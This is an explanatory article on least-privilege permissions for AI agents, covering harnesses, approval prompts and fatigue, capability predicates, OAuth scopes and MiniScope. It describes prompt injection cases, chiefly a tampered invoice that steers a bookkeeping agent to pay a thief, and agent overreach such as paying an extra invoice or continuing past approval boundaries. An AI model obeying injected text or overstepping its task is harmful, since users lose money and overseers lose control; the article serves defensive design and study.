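# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents: exact-effect approvals, task contracts and the cost of asking every time

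## Agents, tools and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software, for example to search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or pay a bill. An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad paragraph because they can have consequential effects, which are changes outside the agent's own workspace that are difficult or impossible to undo, such as payments, sent messages or deletions. Agents therefore need limits, and the most common one is a prompt for a person to approve each action before it happens. Most alternatives set the limits in advance. They draw on the principle of least privilege, an idea used in computer security since the 1970s, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

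### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a request to use one tool with concrete arguments, such as a recipient or a file path. A separate, ordinary program called the harness reads the request and either carries it out or refuses it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. It distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works) and from the platform through which a vendor delivers the agent.

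Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model responds with a block containing a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation, then sends back the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result. The model responds again, perhaps with another tool call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. The model receives each tool's description and result, but never the code behind it.

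Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe this in notation that will be useful later. A proposal is a pair (*t*, **a**), where *t* is a tool and **a** is its arguments. Every tool has an effect type, eff(*t*), which for a coding agent is reading, writing or executing. The harness executes the proposal and appends the observation *o* to the context, the running transcript that the model reads before its next proposal. This transcript contains both the user's request and the text of every document the agent has opened.

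A proposed tool call changes nothing until the harness executes it, so the harness is the obvious place for a check. The check has to be able to block the call. Bouras and colleagues point out that a hook that only observes tool calls is no use for this purpose. For web search, web page retrieval and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and normally reports the call to the developer's application after it has finished. A check in the developer's own code would usually come too late for these tools.

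### A bookkeeper, an invoice and four tools

A hypothetical example illustrates the loop. A bookkeeper asks an agent to pay one supplier's March invoice, EUR 1,840, and to email the supplier a payment note. The agent has four tools: one searches and reads mail, one reads files, one makes bank transfers and one sends mail. The model proposes a mail search for the supplier's name, and the harness returns the messages. The model then proposes to read the invoice file, and the harness returns its text. Finally, the model proposes a bank transfer, with an account number, an amount and a reference as arguments, and then the email.

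Somebody has tampered with this invoice, adding a line of "new bank details" under the total. It falsely states that the supplier has changed banks and that payment must go to the account below, which belongs to a thief. The supplier's real account is among the bookkeeper's saved payees. If the model copies the new number into the transfer, the harness receives a well-formed call to a tool that the agent is allowed to use, and the money goes to the thief. The agent then writes to the supplier to confirm that payment is on its way.

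### Ambient authority

The harness executes that transfer because it works through the bookkeeper's login, and the bank session behind the transfer tool covers every payment the bookkeeper could make, to any payee, up to the bank's limit. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning power that comes with the account or the process, so that, in the words of Bouras and colleagues, "naming a resource is sufficient to act on it." The mail tools are just as broad. The task requires only a few messages from one supplier and one outgoing note, but the tools can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone. The problem is worse with coding agents, since an unrestricted command line can reach the network, read secrets and install software with all the user's privileges.

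When an agent has more permissions than it needs, usually nobody decided that it should. On an ordinary operating system, a program inherits the powers of the user who starts it, and working out beforehand what a task will need takes effort. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes the same thing as a common pattern inside companies, though it gives no figures. A team gives an agent a read-only role. When the work grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants broader access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Other teams grant administrator rights to get a pilot running and never reduce them. An agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can also look low-risk at each connection, while the combination allows actions that no one authorized as a whole. Microsoft adds that teams often cannot say whether their agent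 acts under its own identity, the user's, or a mix of the two.

### What Saltzer and Schroeder asked for in 1975

The remedy, least privilege, is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to information, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (the passage is reprinted in *Principles*, Levchenko's 2017 slides for a computer security course). Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." The first reason they give is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

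Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles affect how to apply least privilege. Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses access unless it has been explicitly permitted. The reason is that people quickly notice a missing permission, because the program refuses a legitimate request, but may not notice a missing prohibition in normal use, because the program allows what it should have refused. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.

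The last principle on the list is psychological acceptability, which means the interface has to be easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly." The mechanism should also match the user's own picture of what needs protecting, because a user who has to translate that picture into a radically different specification language will make errors.

These demands conflict in an agent. Taken to its limit, least privilege requires a separate grant for every payment and every file. If the user has to make each grant, prompts multiply and users give each one less attention, which is called approval fatigue. Clicking "approve" by reflex is not the routine, automatic use of protection that Saltzer and Schroeder meant. The prompt can also fail to match the user's own picture of the task. For example, the bookkeeper thinks "pay this supplier what we owe,"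 but the prompt may show a tool name and a string of arguments. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, but a violation should at least have an explanation.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits how much power a program holds, but it doesn't settle whose power the program is using at a given moment. The classic account of this second problem is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

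Tymshare offered its customers a compiler. To collect statistics on how people used it, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

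Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to express which it meant to use. He found no fault in the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until somebody added the licence. Checking file names would not have helped much, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, some people had legitimate access to the directory that held the billing file, and that file was not the only sensitive one there. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some of the authorities did not concern files. Hardy came to favour capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorizes the program to write to it, so whoever supplies the destination must also supply the right to use it.

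An agent with ambient authority is in the same position as the compiler. Bouras and colleagues call this a confused-deputy problem because the harness has the user's privileges, while the model chooses the names of the things those privileges act on. In the illustration, the bookkeeper supplies the authority to pay and the thief supplies the account number, but the transfer call doesn't record that they came from different people.

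Engineers could rewrite the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but an agent's language model takes in the request and the invoice as a single stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this point and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy." Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, mark untrusted passages or try to detect attacks, but according to the NCSC, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C of the NCSC concludes that developers should aim to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

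### Three ways to do harm, and what a permission can stop

The tampered invoice is a case of prompt injection, in which text in a document, page or tool output steers the agent as if it were an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. Bouras and colleagues cite a real case that went further, the 2025 CurXecute vulnerability in the code editor Cursor. Injected text led to a new configuration file, which let an attacker run code on the user's machine.

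Injected text need not look like a command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, trace three routes from untrusted content to harm. The agent may mistake an instruction in the content for one from the user. Data may flow from one tool call into another where it does not belong, as when passwords from a settings file end up in an outgoing email. Or the content may skew the agent's judgment, as when a paper under review praises itself and the reviewing agent scores it too kindly. For judgment they state an exact condition. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the untrusted data, *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision, and *δ* any inserted text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Then a sound agent satisfies

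*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ *δ* is the data with the insertion. None of the defences they review guarantees this. The false bank details are awkward because they work by two of these routes at once. A model that ignored every instruction in every document might still take the account number from the invoice, since an invoice is where one normally looks for payment details.

Overreach is an action by the agent that goes beyond what the user's task called for, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, the agent finds the supplier's April invoice in the same mail thread and pays that as well. Microsoft describes an agent that helpfully automates a repair and deletes something it should have left alone. Liu lists agents that continue after the operator's intent has changed or after they have reached an explicit approval boundary.

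The agent may also have typed EUR 18,400 by mistake, even though it had the right task and no one misled it. Liu notes that long chains of actions amplify small errors, and that agents sometimes repeat an action after an interruption, which in a payment system means paying twice.

A permission restricts the calls an agent can make, regardless of why the agent makes them. Suppose the harness allows the bookkeeper's agent one transfer of at most EUR 1,840 to the supplier's saved account and one email to the supplier's saved address.

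| What the agent proposes | Cause | Effect of the permission |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 1,840 to the account in the tampered invoice | Prompt injection | Blocks it: wrong account |
| A payment note with another client's records pasted in | Prompt injection | Lets it through: right address |
| A second transfer, for the April invoice | Overreach | Blocks it: one transfer only |
| A transfer of EUR 18,400 | Error | Blocks it: too much |
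| EUR 1,840, although a later email had reduced the bill to EUR 1,480 | Error | Lets it through: within the limit |

A blanket permission to make bank transfers would have blocked none of these. The thief in this example wants the same kind of action the task requires, with one argument changed, so the permission has to restrict the arguments too. Such restrictions work well against overreach and any injection whose goal is outside the task, but they are weakest against errors and injections that stay within what the user granted.

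Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design, which blocks calls the agent lacks permission to make but does not stop the model from following an injected instruction. A permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data to the wrong place. Qu and colleagues observe that permissions cannot control judgment either, because a review agent can be too generous without making an unauthorized call. They also point out that most defences rely on the tools themselves being trustworthy, which is a large assumption when agents load add-ons from strangers. An audit they cite found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 such add-ons.

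### An unsettled vocabulary

Researchers have not agreed on names for most of these concepts. The harness is also called a scaffold, and Anthropic uses both words. In security, "capability" means a permission, but in most writing on AI it means what a model is able to do, and both senses can appear on the same page.

The newer ideas have the most names. A task contract is a set of limits on one task that the agent cannot widen. It is fixed from trusted input before the agent reads anything untrusted. Bouras and colleagues call theirs a task-wide authority ceiling, and the same idea is called frozen task authority elsewhere. An exact-effect approval is a person's consent to one fully specified action, and it becomes void if any detail changes. Papers on that subject use the terms effect binding or consent integrity. These terms overlap but are not exact synonyms. Some name a mechanism in the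 harness and others name a property that the whole system should have, so two papers that appear to disagree may be describing different parts of the same design.

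## Approval of every call and its cost in time and attention

Under per-call approval, the user must approve every tool call, or every call of a broad kind, such as shell commands, before the harness runs it. Nobody has to predict what the task will involve, since the user judges each action as it comes up. But answering the prompts takes time, and they protect only users who read them.

### From the trigger to the answer

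In the bookkeeper example, the agent has read the invoice and now proposes a bank transfer. The harness first applies a trigger, the rule for when to ask for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally had a very broad trigger. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, by default "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (bash is a program that runs typed commands). Other products ask only when a call would reach outside a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) or matches a list of dangerous commands.

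When the trigger fires, the harness holds the call and the agent waits until the user answers, so the user can't leave a long task running unattended. The harness also displays text, sometimes only "Allow this action?" but more often the call itself with its raw arguments.

The usual answers are "once," "no" and "always." "Once" allows only this transfer, so the next one needs its own approval. "No" stops this transfer, but the harness normally reports the refusal to the model, which can then propose another way to reach the same goal. "Always" creates a standing rule in the middle of a task. Its scope depends on what the harness treats as the same action, such as this exact command or any use of the tool, and on whether the rule expires with the session. If the bookkeeper answers "always" and the harness applies that answer to every use of the tool, all later transfers to any account will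 run without a prompt.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared approval mechanisms along six design dimensions.

| Dimension | Common choice in deployed products | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One command or call | A batch of calls, a plan, a file change, wider access |
| How far one answer reaches | One command | One tool, one plan, the whole session, or a reach that varies with risk |
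| What triggers the prompt | No single norm | Every action, leaving a sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, the user's own rules, low confidence on the agent's part |
| Answers on offer | Allow or deny, with an option to remember | Plain allow or deny, editing the arguments, graded levels, approval with comments |
| Relief from repeated prompts | "Always allow" | Automatic approval inside a sandbox, risk screening, approval of the plan, no prompts at all |
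| Information on screen | The raw command on one line | No detail, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after view, a plan, a summary that expands |

Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays accompany the rarer kinds of approval, such as plans and file changes, while the everyday prompt shows a raw command that a non-technical user typically cannot judge. They also consider "always allow," the most common way to reduce repeated prompts, the worst for long-term security, because each click adds to what the agent may do without asking and few users ever revoke those permissions.

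### How common these prompts are

Wang and colleagues examined 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports. Fifteen had approval during a task, sixteen let people set boundaries on files, tools or networks, and fourteen let them write rules. A product counted if it had at least one such mechanism, so the fifteen include agents that ask only at the edge of a sandbox. The count also doesn't measure how often users see a prompt. Only 5 of the 59 academic papers in the same review dealt with approval during a task.

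No product in the sample automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's original request, although five papers proposed ways to do it. Wang and colleagues treat this contrast as a natural experiment and argue that companies working independently all kept people involved because that proved more reliable than the automated alternatives. The counts are weak evidence for that explanation. An approval prompt is easy to build and leaves the decision, and much of the blame, with the user, so companies might adopt it even if it protected nobody.

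Wang and colleagues argue more convincingly that no model, however capable, can recover information the user never gave. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would and wouldn't accept. This is a reason to ask the user something at some point, but not to ask before every command.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found a similar gap between research and products. Of the 21 proposed systems they reviewed that let individual users set permissions, only three ask the user to judge actions during the task, and two of those remember the answer and apply it to later requests. Of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026, four relied on such questions at least some of the time: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. ChatGPT's chat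 mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. The fifth agent, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser. It had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, whereas the chat mode had to ask first.

The permission settings did not always work as labeled. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." Under "Needs approval," it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the call was marked as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. Creating a draft is less serious than sending a message, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have expected a prompt.

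Taking a permission back could also be difficult. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission, even after the user closed and reopened it. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were uninstalling the app and using the operating system's controls, where these existed. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission afterwards.

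The two surveys differ on how much of the safety review these products already leave to a model. Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, while Michael and Roesner saw signs of automated review in both Claude and Codex. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated reviewer would replace most approval prompts in new sessions on several subscription plans.

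### What a 93% approval rate can show

Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The August announcement gives 97%. Anthropic suggests that a rate this high means many users are approving by reflex. It also grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which users are right to approve.

A little algebra shows how little the rate reveals. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* the chance that the user catches a harmful one, and *f* the chance that the user refuses a harmless one, perhaps because the command is clumsy or unnecessary. The approval rate is then

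*A* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *d*).

When harmful calls are rare, a user who catches all of them has almost the same approval rate as one who catches none. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of prompts are harmful and that both users refuse 6% of the harmless ones. The first user then approves 93.1% of all prompts, and the second approves 94.1%.

To support its reading, Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of individual permission requests, so they are willing to refuse when they engage with a question. But users may reject a plan simply because another approach is better. The gap is suggestive, though it would probably exist even if everyone read every permission request.

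The company's data are more convincing as evidence that the prompts annoy users. It reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure measures how many people want fewer interruptions, though some of them may have been reading the prompts carefully until then.

Approval fatigue is a decline in attention over time, which a single approval rate cannot show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent working, until they no longer look closely at what they are approving. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of the practitioners surveyed said their attention to permission requests was limited or had declined. Such reports are more direct evidence than an approval rate, but people can misjudge their own attention. Measuring it requires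 planting harmful requests and counting how many of them users catch.

### The arithmetic of fewer prompts

Suppose that an agent makes *B* harmful proposals and shows the user *N* prompts in all. If the user catches each harmful proposal with probability *d*(*N*), the expected number that get through is

*B*(1 − *d*(*N*)).

Harmless prompts affect this expression only through *N*. Removing them always saves time, but it prevents harm only if *d* rises as *N* falls. If a person is as likely to miss the thief's account number on the first prompt of the day as on the two-hundredth, removing the 199 harmless prompts before it does not make the payment safer.

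A user who takes 8 seconds to answer each of 200 prompts in a day spends about 27 minutes on them, not counting the time the agent waits or the effort of returning to other work. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, each of which interrupts the programmer. Eight seconds also allows little checking. If comparing an account number with the saved payees takes 40 seconds, the same 200 prompts take two hours and 13 minutes, and few people would keep that up.

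Automatic approval inside a sandbox can eliminate many prompts without anyone having to judge them. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that it reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The same reduction would leave 32 prompts and a little over four minutes of clicking in the illustration.

Any filter that removes prompts will also remove some that it should have kept. Suppose that after filtering the user sees *N*′ prompts, which include only *B*′ of the *B* harmful proposals. The rest run without a question. The user now catches *B*′*d*(*N*′) harmful calls where previously the number was *B* *d*(*N*), so the filter reduces the number of harmful calls that get through only if

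*B*′*d*(*N*′) > *B* *d*(*N*).

In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the 5% rate, a user asked to approve ten harmful commands blocks an average of 0.5. If a filter cuts the prompts enough to restore the 17% rate, but wrongly lets two of the ten run unasked, the user blocks about 1.4 of the remaining eight. Even if the filter let seven of the ten run, the user would block about as many as without it.

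That result reflects the reviewers more than the filter, since more than eight of the ten harmful calls get through either way. The figures also call for caution because Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, each tester saw only one planted command, and the company doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have differed from the others in ways besides the number of prompts they had seen. The calculation also counts every harmful call equally, so a filter that lets through one large payment while catching two unwanted file edits would look like an improvement.

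### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked out what happens if a reviewer's reliability does fall with the number of prompts. Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as ones to block. A program called a guard, which combines fixed rules with a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran at once, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer with reliability

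*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20% at the sixty-fifth.

Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that ran, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

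| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking the reviewer about roughly two-thirds of the actions worked better than asking about all of them, because the extra requests tired the reviewer. Asking about fewer than two-thirds left too many actions to a weak guard.

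Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, used no human subjects, and states that the result follows from the assumption. If reviewers' reliability stayed constant at any level above zero, sending them every action would be safest, because each additional review could only catch more. In Turan's calculation without fatigue, which counted a catastrophic miss as 50 times worse than an unnecessary prompt, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The safety case for asking less therefore depends on how steeply attention really declines.

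Anthropic's test supports Turan's assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they tire, but not the assumption that they start out perfectly reliable. The paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below even the 20% floor that Turan set for an exhausted reviewer. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes when fresh, and says the model therefore understates how much danger gets through. The model probably also overstates how much a shorter queue can help, because its simulated reviewer has 80 percentage points of reliability to recover, while the testers' early and late results were only 12 points apart.

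Turan's mix of actions is also unusual. Two-thirds were dangerous because he deliberately chose hard cases, and the guard could catch all the dangerous ones only by flagging nearly all the safe ones as well. Ordinary work presumably contains far more harmless calls that are easy to recognize, so a filter could remove more approval requests with fewer chances of a mistake.

It is also unclear what belongs in *B*. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real users surely also differ over whether an agent should, for instance, install a software package without asking.

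### Habituation before agents

Evidence that people stop reading such screens long predates AI agents. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app in *Android Permissions* (2012). Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online. In a separate laboratory study, they asked 25 people to find and install an app on their own phones, and watched and interviewed them. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed.

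Few of those surveyed understood the list either, and only 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, 20% of the laboratory participants could give concrete details of times they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues concluded that the system was neither a complete success nor a complete failure.

These numbers show that attention was low, but not that it declined with repetition, because nobody compared a person's first installation with the fiftieth. There are also other reasons to skip a screen that lists some of 134 technical permissions and offers no way to refuse just one. A per-call prompt is more specific than the Android list, since it concerns one action that is about to happen rather than everything an app might ever do.

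Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, came closer to testing habit itself. They showed twelve variations of a consent dialog (a 2 × 2 × 3 design) to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text shown before software is installed, the more likely people were to accept. Polite requests and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to consent, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of licence screens had taught people to accept anything that looked like one.

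If they are right, a user can already have the habit from other software when an agent shows its first prompt. That would fit the poor results of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, and it would mean that *d* depends on more than the number of prompts the agent has shown. The experiment shows that appearance affects consent, but it included no harmful request, so it doesn't show how often people consent to something they would regret.

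Browser warnings are the usual example of how better design can restore attention. Wang and colleagues recall that most users ignored the early warnings about faulty security certificates, and that some people argued for abolishing them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe option automatic. Wang and colleagues say this dramatically improved both compliance and security, but they give no figures and don't separate the effects of the three changes. The comparison with agents is also limited, because a browser displays a certificate warning when it finds a fault, whereas an agent that asks before every call displays the same prompt whether or not anything is wrong.

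## Capabilities: stating which effects an agent may cause

If a permission is to restrict arguments as well as tools, it needs an exact form that ordinary code can check. Bouras and colleagues define a capability as a pair

Cap[*e*, *φ*],

where *e* is an effect type, such as reading or writing, and *φ* is a predicate, a test that returns true or false for any given arguments. The harness keeps the agent's capabilities in a store outside the model's context. The model cannot edit the store, so text in an invoice cannot add to it.

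The bookkeeper's agent needs an effect type for paying. Its capability could be Cap[pay, *φ*], where *φ*(account, amount, reference) is true if the account is the one saved for the supplier and the amount is at most EUR 1,840.

### Checking a call

When the model proposes a call (*t*, **a**), the harness looks for a capability in the store with eff(*t*) = *e* and *φ*(**a**) true. If at least one matches, it allows the call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and sends the model a refusal. The transfer to the thief has the right effect type, but the account number makes the predicate false.

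The predicate must test what a call will do, regardless of how the model writes the call. A file path can begin with a permitted folder and still lead outside it, so Bouras and colleagues resolve the path to its real location before comparing it with the permitted one. A predicate also keeps no record of earlier calls, so a second transfer of EUR 1,840 passes the same test as the first. To limit the agent to one transfer, the harness must count transfers or delete the capability after use.

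These capabilities are weaker than the ones Hardy favoured, where a program names a file by presenting the permission to use it. Here the model names files and accounts in plain text, and the harness checks those names against its store. Bouras and colleagues therefore call their system a monitor, not a capability system in the strict sense.

### When one capability is narrower than another

A capability *c*′ = Cap[*e*, *φ*′] is no broader than *c* = Cap[*e*, *φ*], written *c*′ ⪯ *c*, if both have the same effect type and

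for every **a**, *φ*′(**a**) ⇒ *φ*(**a**).

In other words, *c* allows everything that *c*′ allows. Permission to pay the supplier up to EUR 1,840 is narrower than permission to pay any saved payee up to EUR 5,000. When an agent delegates work, a harness can use this test to ensure that a sub-agent receives no more than its share of the task's permissions.

Some pairs of permissions cannot be ranked by breadth. Permission to pay the supplier up to EUR 5,000 is neither narrower nor broader than permission to pay any saved payee up to EUR 1,840, because each allows a payment that the other forbids. Software advertised as granting the "least" permission must handle such pairs.

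The harness must also be able to make the comparison. Bouras and colleagues store each limit as structured data, such as a folder or a list of allowed commands, because code can easily check whether one folder lies inside another but could not do the same for two arbitrary functions.

### Five levels of precision

The bookkeeper's bank could be open to the agent in at least five ways.

| Permission | What it covers | What a misled agent could still do |
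|---|---|---|
| Account-wide access | Everything the bookkeeper's login can do | Pay the thief up to the bank's limit, change saved payees, schedule later payments |
| OAuth scope | Initiating payments | Pay the thief by any kind of payment the scope includes |
| One tool | Single bank transfers | Pay the thief any amount, repeatedly |
| Tool with argument limits | Transfers of up to EUR 1,840 to the supplier's saved account | Pay the supplier twice, or pay too much after the bill has gone down |
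| One named effect | One transfer of exactly EUR 1,840 to that account, with the March invoice number as reference | Make that payment when it is no longer due |

OAuth, in the second row, is the standard way to let an application act on an account without giving it the password. The user consents on the service's page, and the service issues the application a token to present with each request. The token carries scopes, which are permissions the service defines in advance. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope attaches to an operator, such as initiating a transfer, and not to the operation with its operands, such as transferring this amount to this payee. The bank therefore cannot distinguish the transfer to the thief from any other transfer the scope permits.

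Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published as RFC 9396, offer a standard way to state permissions more specifically. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that these requests carry structured authorization details. For the invoice, the request could state the amount and the supplier's account. If the bank supported and enforced those details, it would refuse the transfer to the thief even if the agent had bypassed the harness.

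Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock observes that MCP's authorization layer doesn't define a policy for each tool or its arguments, so the harness or the tool's server must enforce one. He recommends that software finalize the complete request, including the recipient, before checking it, and then execute that same request.

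Each step down the table requires somebody to know more in advance. The bookkeeper's request gives the amount, and the list of saved payees gives the account. If the request had been to pay whatever the supplier was owed, the exact limit would have had to come from the invoice, which the thief changed.

### MiniScope: deriving a small set of scopes

Writing permissions by hand for every task is slow, and permissions written by a language model are only as reliable as the model. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates them from the scopes that services already publish.

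MiniScope first groups tool calls by OAuth scope and records which methods (the individual operations a service offers) each scope allows. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first scope below the second in a hierarchy. Scopes that allow the same methods share one place. The resulting order can differ from what the scopes' names suggest. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events allows fewer methods than the one for reading public events, although its name sounds broader.

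The agent then submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. One method may be available under several scopes, as are 24 of Google Calendar's 37. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore be wasteful, because one slightly broader scope might cover two calls and replace two others. MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, an optimization problem in which each scope *v* is either selected (*x*ᵥ = 1) or not (*x*ᵥ = 0):

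minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

subject to the condition that every call in the plan has at least one selected scope that allows it, either directly or through a scope below it in the hierarchy. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. Suppose, for illustration, that a mail service has a reading scope with 10 methods, a sending scope with 3 and a full-access scope with 40. For a plan to find one message and send another, reading plus sending costs 13 and full access costs 40, so MiniScope selects the first two.

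MiniScope asks the user to approve any selected scopes the agent doesn't already have. The user can approve them for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real login credentials and gives the agent only a session token. It checks each call against the approved scopes before forwarding it to the service. If an email tricks a mail-reading agent into adding a deletion to its plan, the new plan requires a broader scope, so the user sees another request. Zhu and colleagues assume the user then makes the right decision.

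The MiniScope paper tested its method on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests generated by a language model. For comparison, it also gave language models the plan and the list of scopes and asked them for the least permission. Commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. On average, the models' choices allowed between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the model and the kind of task. These results measure agreement with MiniScope's own definition of "least," so a model that preferred fewer write operations to fewer operations overall would score lower.

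Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what their advertised tools needed, and found that six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors advertised only tools for reading, but their scopes also allowed changes and deletions.

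MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how freely the simulated user granted lasting permission. A language model playing one user answered a quarter as many prompts as it did under a system that asked about each method separately. The evaluation involved no real people and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

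MiniScope would not protect the bookkeeper's money, because once the user has approved a scope for payments, it doesn't stop the agent from using the same tool with different arguments, or another tool in the same scope. Zhu and colleagues chose this level of permission because they feared that asking about every recipient would overwhelm users. They suggest that a later version could limit the permission to the recipient named in the plan. The hierarchy also doesn't account for which data a method reaches. It puts Google Calendar's scopes for public events and for events the user owns in the same place because they allow the same methods, although a user might care a great deal about the difference.

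### When there is no smallest set

A task may have no single least set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested for this using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Xu called a set of permissions minimal if it was sufficient for the task and no other sufficient set allowed only part of what it allowed. At least two minimal sets, neither contained in the other, existed for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to services such as Outlook and Teams, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from groupings in the tables, so the percentages describe the tables, not how often working agents meet the problem.

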